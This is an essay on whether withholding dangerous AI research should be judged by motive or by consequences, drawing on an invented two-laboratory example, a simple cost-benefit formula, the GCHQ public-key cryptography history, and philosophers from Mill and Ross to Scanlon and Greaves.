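# Should Withholding AI Research Be Judged by Motive or by Consequences?

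## What is being judged when research is withheld

Scientists normally publish what they find so that others can check it and build on it. Sometimes they keep a result back because they think it is dangerous. A biologist may leave the steps for making a virus out of a paper, and an AI company may decline to release a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. Withholding means keeping back, delaying, redacting or restricting access to a research result, method, dataset or trained model that its makers would otherwise have shared. People who withhold research often cite safety, while critics often suspect another reason, such as staying ahead of competitors. The resulting debate tends to mix up the question of why the research was withheld with the question of whether withholding it did any good.

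In December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026; OpenAI, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The statement explains that finding such weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. It does not explain the secrecy, though the reason is presumably that attackers could use the details. Before deciding whether the companies did right, one must choose whether to judge the decision to keep the methods secret, the companies that made it, the general practice it belongs to, or the announcement.

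### The forms withholding takes

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides a decision about release into what to release, when, and to whom. Each common form of withholding limits at least one of these.

- *Silence.* The holder does not tell the public that the result exists.
- *Delay.* The holder publishes later. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to the Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).
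- *Redaction.* The holder publishes the result without the dangerous details. Anthropic and OpenAI redacted heavily. Neither they nor the government even named the affected standards, as Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported.
- *Staged release.* The holder publishes weaker versions, or gives access to chosen groups, before a general release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites OpenAI's language model GPT-2 as the canonical example.
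- *Vetted access.* Only approved users get in. OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model but reserved the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

These forms can be combined. OpenAI limited Astra to vetted users and described that limit as an initial one, so it was both vetted access and a staged release. Researchers can also be open about a delay. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers who delay a release announce at once that the material exists and why they are holding it back.

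What the holder withholds matters as much as how. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the possible outputs of AI research, from basic insights through detailed results, code and datasets to trained networks and easy-to-use tools. An expert may need only the idea, while someone with little skill needs the tool. A trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are close to such a tool because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Whether to withhold a whole model is a current question at the leading companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that employees there fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release.

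People also withhold research for reasons unrelated to misuse. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends keeping some test questions private, so that evaluators can check whether a model does well only on questions that were already public. A more awkward case is research withheld because its findings are unwelcome. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. They said it had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so a wish to hide unfavorable results about Google can't be the whole explanation. According to the summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind responded to wider criticism of its publication rules by saying that they show researchers early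 on which work they can publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

Full openness was never the norm in AI research. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that few researchers always published runnable systems, and that many left out the models, data or code needed for straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. A laboratory that never releases code is therefore not withholding research, in the sense used here, when it publishes another paper without code. One can still ask whether never releasing code is a good policy.

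### Two laboratories

In an invented example, two laboratories, Haven and Summit, independently discover the same method for training AI models to break into computer systems. Both know the method is dangerous. Each announces that it is holding back a result "for safety reasons", keeps the method secret for a year, and then publishes it.

Haven's directors fear that criminals would use the method. Summit's directors want to keep their lead over competitors, and the danger to the public played no part in their decision. Suppose that everything else is the same, including the precautions they take and the people they consult. (Either laboratory could end the other's secret by publishing. But that is equally true of both, so it doesn't affect the comparison.)

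Anthropic and OpenAI resemble the two invented laboratories only in that each separately found something dangerous and withheld the details. Their joint statement is no evidence that their motives differ, and neither laboratory represents either company.

### Motives, reasons and effects

The philosopher Steven Sverdlik defines the motive of an action as the agent's ultimate desire that explains why the action occurred or had some feature. In a review of Sverdlik's *Motive and Rightness*, Pendergraft gives the example of wanting a cup of coffee because he thinks it will make him more alert. His desire to be alert is the motive, because his desire for coffee depends on it.

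In the laboratory example, Haven's directors want secrecy to keep people safe from attack, and Summit's want it to stay ahead. Their intention, what they set out to do, is the same. Both want to keep the method out of other people's hands for a year. They also share a stated reason, the justification they give to others, which is that publication would be dangerous. It really would be, so Summit's announcement makes a true claim about the method but gives a false account of why Summit kept quiet.

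Foreseen effects are also distinct from motives. Haven wants to keep a weapon from criminals and Summit wants to leave its competitors behind, but the directors of each laboratory can see that secrecy will do both. A list of who benefited from a decision therefore can't by itself establish the motive.

The actual effects of withholding research may differ from what anyone foresaw. A third group might independently discover Haven's method after three months and publish it, which would end most of the benefit of withholding it, however good the original decision was. In the cryptography case, Johnson describes how the lack of detail led to dire speculation, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. The secrecy was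 only part of the cause. In the same week, Anthropic published unrelated work on a theoretical attack against newer encryption standards, and the government issued warnings that seemed to conflict. The companies had consulted officials about what to disclose and when, but that doesn't establish whether anyone expected the reaction. The alarm was therefore one of the disclosure's effects, but it is poor evidence of why the companies kept the details secret.

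A company's motive is also shorthand for the motives of the several people who make the decision, and they may want different things. Outsiders see the stated reason and some of the effects, and have to infer the rest. Whittlestone and Ovadya anticipated that laboratories could exploit this, and called for established processes to prevent them from using misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. Real motives are also likely to be more mixed than those of Haven and Summit. When OpenAI restricted Astra, both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public while trying to reassure governments about risk, according to Axios. A cautious release could help with both.

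### Four objects of judgement

The first thing to judge is the act of keeping the method secret for a year. Its effects are the same in both cases, so a judge who looks only at effects must give Haven and Summit the same verdict. Philosophers disagree about whether Summit's motive could still make its act impermissible. Sverdlik thinks motives sometimes matter in this way, while T. M. Scanlon thinks they seldom do in their own right.

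There is much less disagreement about how to judge the people and the organisation. As Pendergraft notes, almost everyone grants that motives can affect judgements of character, including many who deny that motives affect whether an act is right. If withholding was right, Haven's directors acted with moral worth, meaning they deserve credit for doing the right thing for the right reason, while Summit's directors, who did the same thing, deserve little or none.

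Suppose that each laboratory turns its decision into a standing policy. Haven will withhold whatever criminals could use, and Summit whatever competitors could use. Both rules cover this method, but over ten years they would lead the laboratories to withhold very different results. Summit would publish a dangerous finding with no commercial value and withhold a harmless one that gave it an edge. The effects of a policy are those of all the decisions made under it, and motive matters here because it shaped the rule. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to think in terms of policy even when deciding about a single paper. Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have them ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

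The public statement is honest if the stated reason for withholding matches the real one, so neither the motive nor the effects of withholding can settle its honesty alone. Haven's announcement is honest, while Summit's uses the same words but is misleading, and would be even if the year of secrecy prevented a disaster. Statements also have their own effects. Caputo and colleagues describe the companies' joint statement as part of a coordinated effort with the government to calm fears after a week of mixed messages. Someone could approve of keeping the cryptographic methods secret and still think that the companies and the government explained the secrecy badly.

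A critic can therefore consistently hold that Summit acted permissibly, deserves no credit, follows a bad policy and misled the public. Much of the disagreement over motive and consequences arises because people give one of these verdicts and their listeners mistake it for another.

Three schools of thought would ask laboratories different questions about withholding research. A consequentialist, who judges by outcomes, would ask whether a year of secrecy could be expected to prevent more harm than it caused, given the evidence at the time. A virtue ethicist, who starts from character, would ask whether an honest and public-spirited laboratory would have done the same thing for the same reason. A proceduralist would ask who made the decision, whom they consulted, and whether anyone independent could review it. In November 2026, cryptographers set up a Cryptography Incident Review Group to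 assess claimed advances in code-breaking (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*), which might help with independent review.

### Why compare AI, cryptography and biosecurity

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it can be used for good or harm, and other fields faced that problem earlier. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) recommended borrowing from fields with more mature methods, such as computer security. Whittlestone and Ovadya point to biology, where specialist organisations classify microorganisms by risk. But a practice that works in one field may fail in another, and Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers have borrowed too readily from computer security. Three differences between AI and computer security matter most.

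One factor is how fast defenders can fix a flaw. Programmers can often repair ordinary software within weeks and send the repair out automatically, so a short delay before publication is a sensible routine. A weakness in the mathematics of a cipher is harder to deal with, because everyone who uses the cipher has to switch to another. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, even after bringing forward a date that had been several years away. In biology there may be no fix at all. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which had no vaccine when they wrote. They suspect that openness also improves security less in AI than in software.

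Another factor is how easily a result can be copied and used. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without equipment, money and further expertise. A recipe for a pathogen still calls for laboratory skill, whereas model weights are a file that can simply be copied. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor its use and withdraw it, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out. It can't do either with copies that other people have downloaded.

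The last is who has the knowledge or could soon get it. Silence may protect the public for years if only a few careful specialists can produce a result, but it may protect nobody if potential attackers are among the world's best researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, and they concede in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Keeping knowledge among a few holders also has a drawback. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that dangerous knowledge may be impossible to recall once it spreads, but grants open-access advocates' point that restriction concentrates power among those who already have it.

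## Judging by consequences when the benefits are uncertain

To judge Haven's year of secrecy by its consequences, one has to compare it with publication. Secrecy protects people from misuse for as long as it lasts, but for all that time they also go without whatever good the result would have done them. A simple sum sets the two against each other:

Net value of withholding = T × (M − B − D) − C

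- T is the number of years until independent rediscovery, when another party reaches the result on its own.
- M is the harm from misuse that withholding prevents each year.
- B is the benefit that science and users lose each year.
- D is the defensive benefit lost each year, meaning the protection people would have built if they had known about the danger.
- C is the one-off cost in trust, since secrecy makes people more suspicious of the laboratory.

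Suppose that M is 10, B is 4, D is 3 and C is 3, all in the same units. Each year of secrecy then has a net benefit of 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. If rediscovery takes eighteen months, the total is 1.5 × 3 − 3 = +1.5, so withholding did some good. If it takes six months, the total is 0.5 × 3 − 3 = −1.5, so withholding did net harm. Withholding breaks even when rediscovery takes C / (M − B − D) years, which here is one year. The method is equally dangerous in both cases, so a laboratory can be right about the danger and still do net harm by withholding the method if someone else soon rediscovers it.

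The answer depends heavily on M. If M is 8 instead of 10, a year of secrecy is worth only 1 and the break-even point moves from one year to three. If M is 7, no delay is long enough to break even. The holder might also lower D from 3 to 1 by warning the people who would have to build the defences, and the break-even point would then come after about seven months.

The biggest simplification is using a single T for everyone, because who is likely to rediscover a result matters as much as when. A university group that rediscovers the method will probably publish it, which ends both the protection and the losses from withholding. A criminal group will keep it secret. Suppose criminals find the method after six months and the public learns of it after eighteen. Withholding then prevents 5 units of misuse but loses 10.5 units of benefit and defence and 3 units of trust. The total is −8.5, far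 worse than if everyone had learned of the method after six months.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe built their 2020 framework to work out whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than defenders. In the terms of the sum, they compare M with D. They deliberately leave out B, so they present their result as one input to a decision about publishing.

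To assess how much publication helps attackers, they first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. They then ask whether attackers could use it, which depends on whether they read and understand the research, how much else they would need, and whether they could use defensive knowledge to attack, for example by studying a detector to learn how to evade it. The attackers who gain most from publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. An original insight mostly helps groups that were almost capable of reaching it themselves, while a trained model's weights help those who can't afford to train one.

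Publication helps defenders if they would not otherwise have known about the problem, if it leads more people to work on it, and if a solution exists and is easy to spread. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing a flaw in computer security usually led to a repair, but the only complete remedy for this one was to replace master-key systems, building by building. Nuclear research is a more extreme case because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help someone build a bunker.

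Software flaws are at the other end of the range. They are quick to repair, which is one reason to publish after only a short delay. Another is that attackers may well find them without help, since flaws are in constant supply and easier to find than scientific discoveries.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed this reasoning without checking that it fitted their field. The team behind Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, published it, arguing that attackers could build their own and defenders needed something to study. But AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Detectors may not solve the problem either. When Grover's makers used one to filter out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder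 to detect. Screening telephone calls for artificial voices could require surveillance and would sometimes flag genuine callers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

That conclusion dates from a time when the worry was fake text and voices. It applies less clearly to a method like Haven's, which targets computer systems. Programmers can repair each flaw that such a method finds, which revives the case for disclosure. But those repairs wouldn't stop attackers from using the method to find new flaws.

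The framework contains no estimate of how long rediscovery takes in AI, and the available examples are hard to interpret. OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it was holding back the larger versions of GPT-2, and by October two master's students had replicated the model and published their version. They worked from OpenAI's account of GPT-2, so their success shows how fast others could copy a published method rather than how fast they would have discovered it. Anthropic and OpenAI's separate discoveries in cryptography suggest that rediscovery was a realistic possibility there, but outsiders can't calculate the gap without the dates. Repair in that case looks slow. If AI makes both research and repair faster, the case for long secrecy weakens, because T falls and D rises. If it speeds up only research, secrets will be short-lived and defenders may not be ready when they end.

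### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

An older case, from cryptography, has known start and end dates. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering keys safely was expensive. According to *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999), in 1969 the British military asked James Ellis, a cryptographer at Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, to look into the problem.

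In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that he got the idea from a wartime report on telephone security. The report proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear the noise, but the recipient, who knew exactly what it was, could subtract it. They didn't need a shared key because the recipient took part in the scrambling. Ellis proved that written messages could in principle be protected in the same way, but he couldn't find a practical method.

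In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a way for people to send encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and makes the product public. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting the message requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to recover from the product. Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson tried to find a flaw in this method, failed, and came up with another solution. In his final version, two people exchange numbers in the open and each use what they receive to calculate the same secret key. The general approach is now called public-key cryptography and protects online payments.

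GCHQ kept all of this secret while American researchers, at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached the same results.

| Result | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | Nearly six and a half years |
| Encryption with primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | Nearly three and a half years |
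| Key exchange | Williamson, written up in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Three months from the write-up, longer from the idea |

GCHQ routinely classified such work, so at first it was hardly withholding something it would otherwise have shared. It made a deliberate choice later, when Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976. Williamson wanted GCHQ to go public and block the patent, but his managers overruled him.

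The secrecy seems to have gained little. GCHQ didn't use the invention at the time. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says the agency considered it seriously but decided, correctly in his view, that it needed too much computation for the computers of the day. Schneier notes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the first military device to use public-key cryptography did not appear until the 1980s. Any gain must therefore have come from denying the idea to others. But other countries' computers were presumably slow too, which would have kept M small just as it kept B small.

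GCHQ's American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), expected harm once the idea was public. Bomgardner, in *Non-Secret Encryption*, quotes an NSA mathematician who warned in 1979 that the agency's technical advantage "will certainly be eroded". Bomgardner, who works for the NSA's own history centre, observes that "the cryptologic world did not end" and the agency carried on with its mission. That suggests the fears were exaggerated but doesn't show they were baseless, since an agency can lose a good deal of intelligence and still carry on.

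The losses were small as well, but mainly because the secret didn't last. Singh thinks it quite possible that GCHQ would never have revealed the work. Without the American researchers, the losses would have grown every year as computers improved and the internet spread. Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, credited academic researchers and the internet industry with the technology's transforming power. He admitted in *Front doors and strong locks* (2016) that "We were not instinctively keen to share." Treating B as constant would be badly wrong here, because secrecy that did almost no harm in 1973 could have been ruinous by 1995. This is a good reason to review old secrets regularly.

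GCHQ stayed silent until December 1997, two decades after the last of these results had become public. According to Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, there was "really nothing to be lost" by revealing the work by the mid-1980s, and managers thought the credit might help them win customers. They dropped the plan when a retired intelligence officer's memoirs embarrassed the government. GCHQ changed its policy because Cocks was due to speak at an open conference, where he might have had to lie if someone asked whether he had invented the method. Ellis had died a month before the disclosure. He had written that cryptographers by custom reveal a secret only after showing clearly that continued secrecy has no further benefit, which helps explain the delay, since under that rule a secret is kept whenever nobody makes the case for revealing it.

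The early secrecy probably did little good or harm. The last twenty years of secrecy denied three people credit and made Cocks dodge colleagues' questions, with almost no benefit.

### Actual and expected consequences

That verdict relies on hindsight. Cocks told Chalkdust that he "certainly did not foresee where technology would go", and his managers probably could not foresee this any better. Consequentialists disagree about whether to judge an act by its actual consequences or its expected ones, meaning the possible outcomes weighted by their probability on the evidence at the time.

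In a standard example, which Feldman credits to the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor called Jill can give her patient John one of three drugs. Drug B will certainly cure him partially. Of drugs A and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Suppose that a complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40 and death −100. A and C then each have an expected value of −25, which is half of 50 plus half of −100, while B has an expected value of 40.

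Suppose A is in fact the cure. If we judge by actual consequences, Jill ought to prescribe it, but doing so on her evidence would be reckless. She should prescribe B, even though she knows it is not the best drug for John. The example is a strong reason to judge decisions by their expected consequences. It also fits many cases of withholding. Full publication or complete secrecy might turn out best, but either could end in disaster. Telling only the people who can build defences is often like prescribing B, because it is unlikely to be the best option but avoids the worst outcomes.

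Feldman doubts that expected value makes consequentialism any more practical. A decision-maker who can't predict what will happen may be no better at listing every possible outcome and giving each a probability. Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* that comparing options requires only the difference in their expected values, not the total for each. The sum at the start of this section is such a difference. A laboratory can leave out everything that would be the same whether or not it published, but it still has to estimate T and M.

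Judging by actual consequences also makes the verdict depend on luck. Suppose two laboratories have identical evidence and both withhold similar results for a year. A stranger rediscovers the first result within weeks, while the second stays secret and no serious attack takes place. Many people would think better of the second laboratory, although neither controlled the difference. Philosophers call this moral luck, and judging the decision by its expected consequences removes it. This standard doesn't excuse a laboratory that never tried to find out who else was working on the problem, because poor evidence can be the laboratory's own fault.

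### Harms that never happen

Even with hindsight, M is hard to measure. It is the difference between the misuse that took place and the misuse that would have taken place after publication, and nobody can observe the latter. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks this is a problem for any theory that judges acts by their actual consequences. Such a theory can compare an act with its alternatives only if there is a fact about exactly what would have happened otherwise, and Hajek finds that assumption highly dubious.

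The practical difficulty remains even if such facts exist, because withholding that works well produces almost no evidence that it was needed. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that its method is dangerous. It withholds the method, and a year passes without an attack. If the method is dangerous, the chance of a year without an attack was 90% with secrecy and would have been 20% with publication. If the method is harmless, a year without an attack was certain either way. The laboratory should therefore lower its estimate of the danger only to about 47%. Had it published and seen no attack, it should have lowered the estimate to about 17%.

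When a laboratory withholds a result, it can count every year without misuse as a success, while a critic can treat the same years as proof that the warning was mistaken. The benefits of publishing are also hard to judge, because nobody can identify the discoveries that other scientists would have made with the withheld result. The best evidence tends to come when secrecy ends. The NSA's fears about public-key cryptography became testable only because outsiders published it. To let others check its judgement, a laboratory could record in advance what misuse it expects and how soon it expects rediscovery, then publish those predictions when it releases the result.

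### The cluelessness objection

The sum also leaves out everything after rediscovery, though the effects of a decision continue indefinitely. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this undermines consequentialism altogether, because if consequences determine what is right, we have no idea what is right. On his account, small acts change the timing of other people's days, and so which children they conceive. What those children and their descendants do will matter far more than anything the person who acted could foresee. A doctor who saved a pregnant woman centuries ago might have saved an ancestor of Hitler.

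Greaves accepts much of this about actual consequences. Distant effects don't fade, and they can't be relied on to cancel out, because the sum of random steps tends to drift further from zero as more are added. But she argues that they do cancel in expected value. Every story in which helping someone across the road leads to a future dictator has an equally plausible counterpart in which not helping does. With no evidence favouring either, we should give them equal probability, so they make no difference to the choice.

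Lenman rejects the principle behind this reply, that we should give equal probability to possibilities the evidence doesn't distinguish. Applied without limits, the principle leads to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover is a single colour, the chance that it is red seems to be one half when the options are red and not red, but much lower when you list every colour. Greaves grants this but thinks some restricted version must still be right, since everyday reasoning about coin tosses and the statistics of medical trials depend on something like it.

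She takes more seriously the cases where there are specific reasons to expect one option to have better long-term effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. Her example is a charity that prevents child deaths from malaria and so may also affect population size, for better or worse. Withholding AI research can involve complex cluelessness too. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that a delay may give people time to build defences, while reduced openness may give a few wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. These two effects are not symmetrical, so the argument about the dictator doesn't apply.

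One way to represent such a predicament is with several probability estimates at once. Suppose a laboratory's evidence doesn't favor an expected T of eighteen months over one of six months, or the reverse. With the earlier numbers, withholding is worth +1.5 on one estimate and −1.5 on the other. Greaves compares three rules for such cases. A liberal rule permits any option unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so the laboratory may publish or withhold. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so the laboratory may do neither. The third rule leaves it indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. Greaves thinks the third rule best captures why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. She also wonders how much the discomfort matters, because decisions about careers, taxes and wars have the same structure and most people manage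 to make them.

Other philosophers disagree about how serious the objection is. Dorsey (2012) argues in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* that the objection should trouble consequentialists no more than radical scepticism troubles people who believe in a real world. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Changing moral theories would not help much, since any plausible theory gives some weight to consequences.

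When applied to withholding, the objection is strongest against grand claims. A laboratory that defends a secret by predicting its effects on the next century has very little evidence for its prediction. A prediction that criminals would use the method within a year is uncertain too, but people who know how criminals operate can assess it.

### From one decision to a policy

One reply to Lenman is that consequentialists can evaluate general strategies instead of single acts. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues that we have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and therefore to adopt strategies based on them. A security researcher may have no idea whether a month's delay will help with a particular flaw, but still have good grounds for always warning the software's maker first. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist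 Ethics*, similarly argues that consequentialists should recommend making moral decisions mostly by rules.

Thinking about policies also changes the sum, because T depends partly on what other laboratories do. Suppose Haven and Summit each expect the other to publish within six months. Each calculates that withholding is worth −1.5, and so each publishes. If both withheld, the next discovery might be three years away. Three years of secrecy would be worth 9, and after each laboratory paid 3 in trust, 3 would remain. Each laboratory's pessimism about the other led to the worse result. (With more laboratories, it becomes likelier that one of them will underestimate the danger and publish, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.)

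The example supports Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to set aside other groups' plans and decide as if for the whole field. Researchers should still count the chance that attackers will discover the result themselves, because a norm among scientists might stop them from publishing but won't stop a criminal or a hostile government from doing the research.

Other laboratories are watching what Haven does, so withholding could influence them even if Haven knows for certain that Summit will publish next week. This is the best answer to the objection that withholding would then protect people for a week at most, and so looks like following a rule for its own sake. OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and Whittlestone and Ovadya note that norms may be worth developing early if much more dangerous systems are coming, even if current ones don't need them.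 A decision that loses 1.5 on its own could be worthwhile if it makes later cooperation more likely.

But precedent can also do harm. If laboratories follow the example by withholding harmless results, the field loses B on each one. A laboratory could also defend almost any secret by appealing to the example it sets, so it should have some evidence that others will follow. The response to GPT-2's delayed release was mixed. Grover's makers at first gave the larger model's weights only to researchers who asked, then released them to everyone several months later. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, criticised OpenAI's delay, and his team published its own language model in full straight away.

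## Does the reason for withholding affect whether it is permissible?

The sum for withholding has no term for motive, so it doesn't distinguish Haven, which wants to protect the public, from Summit, which wants to keep its lead. Many philosophers who would never use such a sum agree that Summit's motive doesn't affect whether it may keep the method secret, though they fault Summit's directors for having that motive.

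### Mill and Ross on doing right for a bad reason

As Sverdlik recounts in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, the utilitarian John Stuart Mill wrote in 1861 that saving someone from drowning is right whether the rescuer acts out of duty or in the hope of payment. For Mill, the motive affects only what we should think of the rescuer.

J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman, objected that if a tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape, and the tyrant rescues him in order to torture him, the rescue is surely not right. Mill replied in a footnote to *Utilitarianism* that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in intention as well as motive, because his rescue is the first step of a much worse act. If Summit had kept its method secret in order to break into its competitors' computers, Mill could condemn the secrecy in the same way. But Summit has no such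 plan. Its directors have the same intention as Haven's, so Mill would have to judge the two acts alike.

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross rejected utilitarianism but reached the same conclusion about motives. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) held that our duty is to do certain acts, whatever our motives. He used "act" for the thing done and "action" for doing it from a particular motive, so a right act can be a morally bad action. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, Gibbard describes a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for good publicity. The tyrant was right to spare the man, though he deserves no admiration. Anyone who thinks his motive made the act wrong has to say what he should have done instead, and torturing the man would have been far worse. Similarly, if publishing would have armed criminals, a critic who calls Summit's secrecy wrong can hardly wish that Summit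 had published.

The critic could answer that Summit should have kept the method secret for a better reason. Ross's main argument against this is that we can have a duty to do only what we can do, and nobody can produce a motive in himself at a moment's notice. Ross thought people do have a duty to cultivate good motives, and Summit's directors might learn to care about the public over several years, but they must decide about the method now.

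Crisp points out a gap in this argument in *The Right and the Morally Good*. Some people already have the better motive, and Ross hasn't shown that they have no duty to act from it. In a later lecture, *The General Nature of What Is Right*, Ross considered such people and said that their duty is still only to do the act that the good motive favours. If I ought to help someone, that is because I think the act will benefit them, and acting out of love adds nothing to the duty. This is plausible, but Ross's opponents deny it, so the argument about what we can do doesn't settle the matter alone.

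Ross had better evidence in how people deliberate. He observed that when we try to work out our duty, we look at what each act would do to other people and whether it would keep or break a promise. We examine our own motives mainly to guard against self-deception. Summit's directors should ask themselves whether they are exaggerating the danger because secrecy is profitable. But even if they find that they want to keep their lead, they still have to work out how dangerous the method is.

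### Scanlon's two questions

Scanlon built a fuller theory on a similar observation. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, he imagines that he has made a promise and could profit by breaking it. If he breaks it, we can criticise him for treating profit as a good enough reason. But if he asks beforehand why he has to keep it, the answer is that he promised, not that he would be aiming at his own benefit by breaking it.

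Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, describes the distinction between deliberative and critical questions in Scanlon's 2008 book *Moral Dimensions*. The deliberative question is whether a person may do something. The critical question is whether the person gave the right considerations the right weight in deciding to do it. Scanlon thinks that motives bear directly on the critical question, and that people mistakenly treat its answer as settling the deliberative one.

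Suppose Summit's directors ask an adviser whether they may keep the method secret for a year. The adviser will want to know how dangerous the method is and what the public would lose. It would be odd for the answer to depend on whether the directors are doing it for the money. Scanlon uses a similar case, adapted from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which an air force commander asks the prime minister whether a planned raid is permissible. The prime minister would ask about the target and the likely civilian deaths, not the commander's intentions. Thomson also describes a doctor who gives a dying patient a lethal dose of painkiller and relishes the thought of the patient's death. If the dose is otherwise permissible, the patient shouldn't have to wait for a kinder doctor to come on duty. By the same reasoning, the public shouldn't have to go unprotected until a laboratory with better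 motives discovers the method.

Scanlon can also explain why Summit's motive seems to make its secrecy wrong. Suppose Summit had promised its funders that it would publish everything. A serious danger to the public could justify an exception to that promise, but a commercial lead could not. If the method were harmless, Summit would wrong its funders by keeping it secret. We would naturally complain that Summit did it for money, but the secrecy would be wrong because it broke a promise without adequate justification. In the original example the method is dangerous, so the justification exists whether or not the directors care about the danger.

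The commander's raid belongs to a long debate about the doctrine of double effect, which in its usual forms treats harm we aim at as harder to justify than equal harm we merely foresee. Haven foresees that its competitors will fall behind, while Summit aims at it. But losing ground to a competitor is hardly the sort of injury the doctrine was meant to rule out, so even people who accept the doctrine have little reason to condemn Summit. The closest case to Summit's is Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's pilot, who bombs an ammunition factory solely for personal gain. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, defends Scanlon's approach and holds that the pilot acts permissibly but can still be blamed for his reason. Wołk also thinks Scanlon refutes only a strict form of the doctrine, leaving room for more moderate versions.

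In the earlier paper, Scanlon explained, without appealing to intention, why certain acts are wrong, but he left open whether intention ever makes an act wrong in its own right.

### Where Scanlon lets intention count

In *Moral Dimensions* Scanlon accepts that intention sometimes affects permissibility indirectly. (He uses "intention" broadly, for the reasons a person acts on, so the point covers motives too.)

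An intention can help predict what someone will do next. If Summit wants secrecy only to protect its lead, it may refuse to warn the makers of vulnerable software, because a warning would alert its competitors. It may also drop the secrecy as soon as the lead is gone. In the original example neither happens, since both laboratories take the same precautions and publish after a year. But an outsider who knew the directors' motives at the start would have had good reason to expect worse consequences from Summit's secrecy. The outsider would be objecting to the risk of later misconduct, which a binding agreement could reduce without changing anyone's motive.

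Intention also matters in what Scanlon calls "expression" cases, where people present themselves as acting for certain reasons. His example is someone who pretends to care about a rich relative's health in order to benefit from the will. Summit does something similar when it announces that it is withholding a result "for safety reasons".

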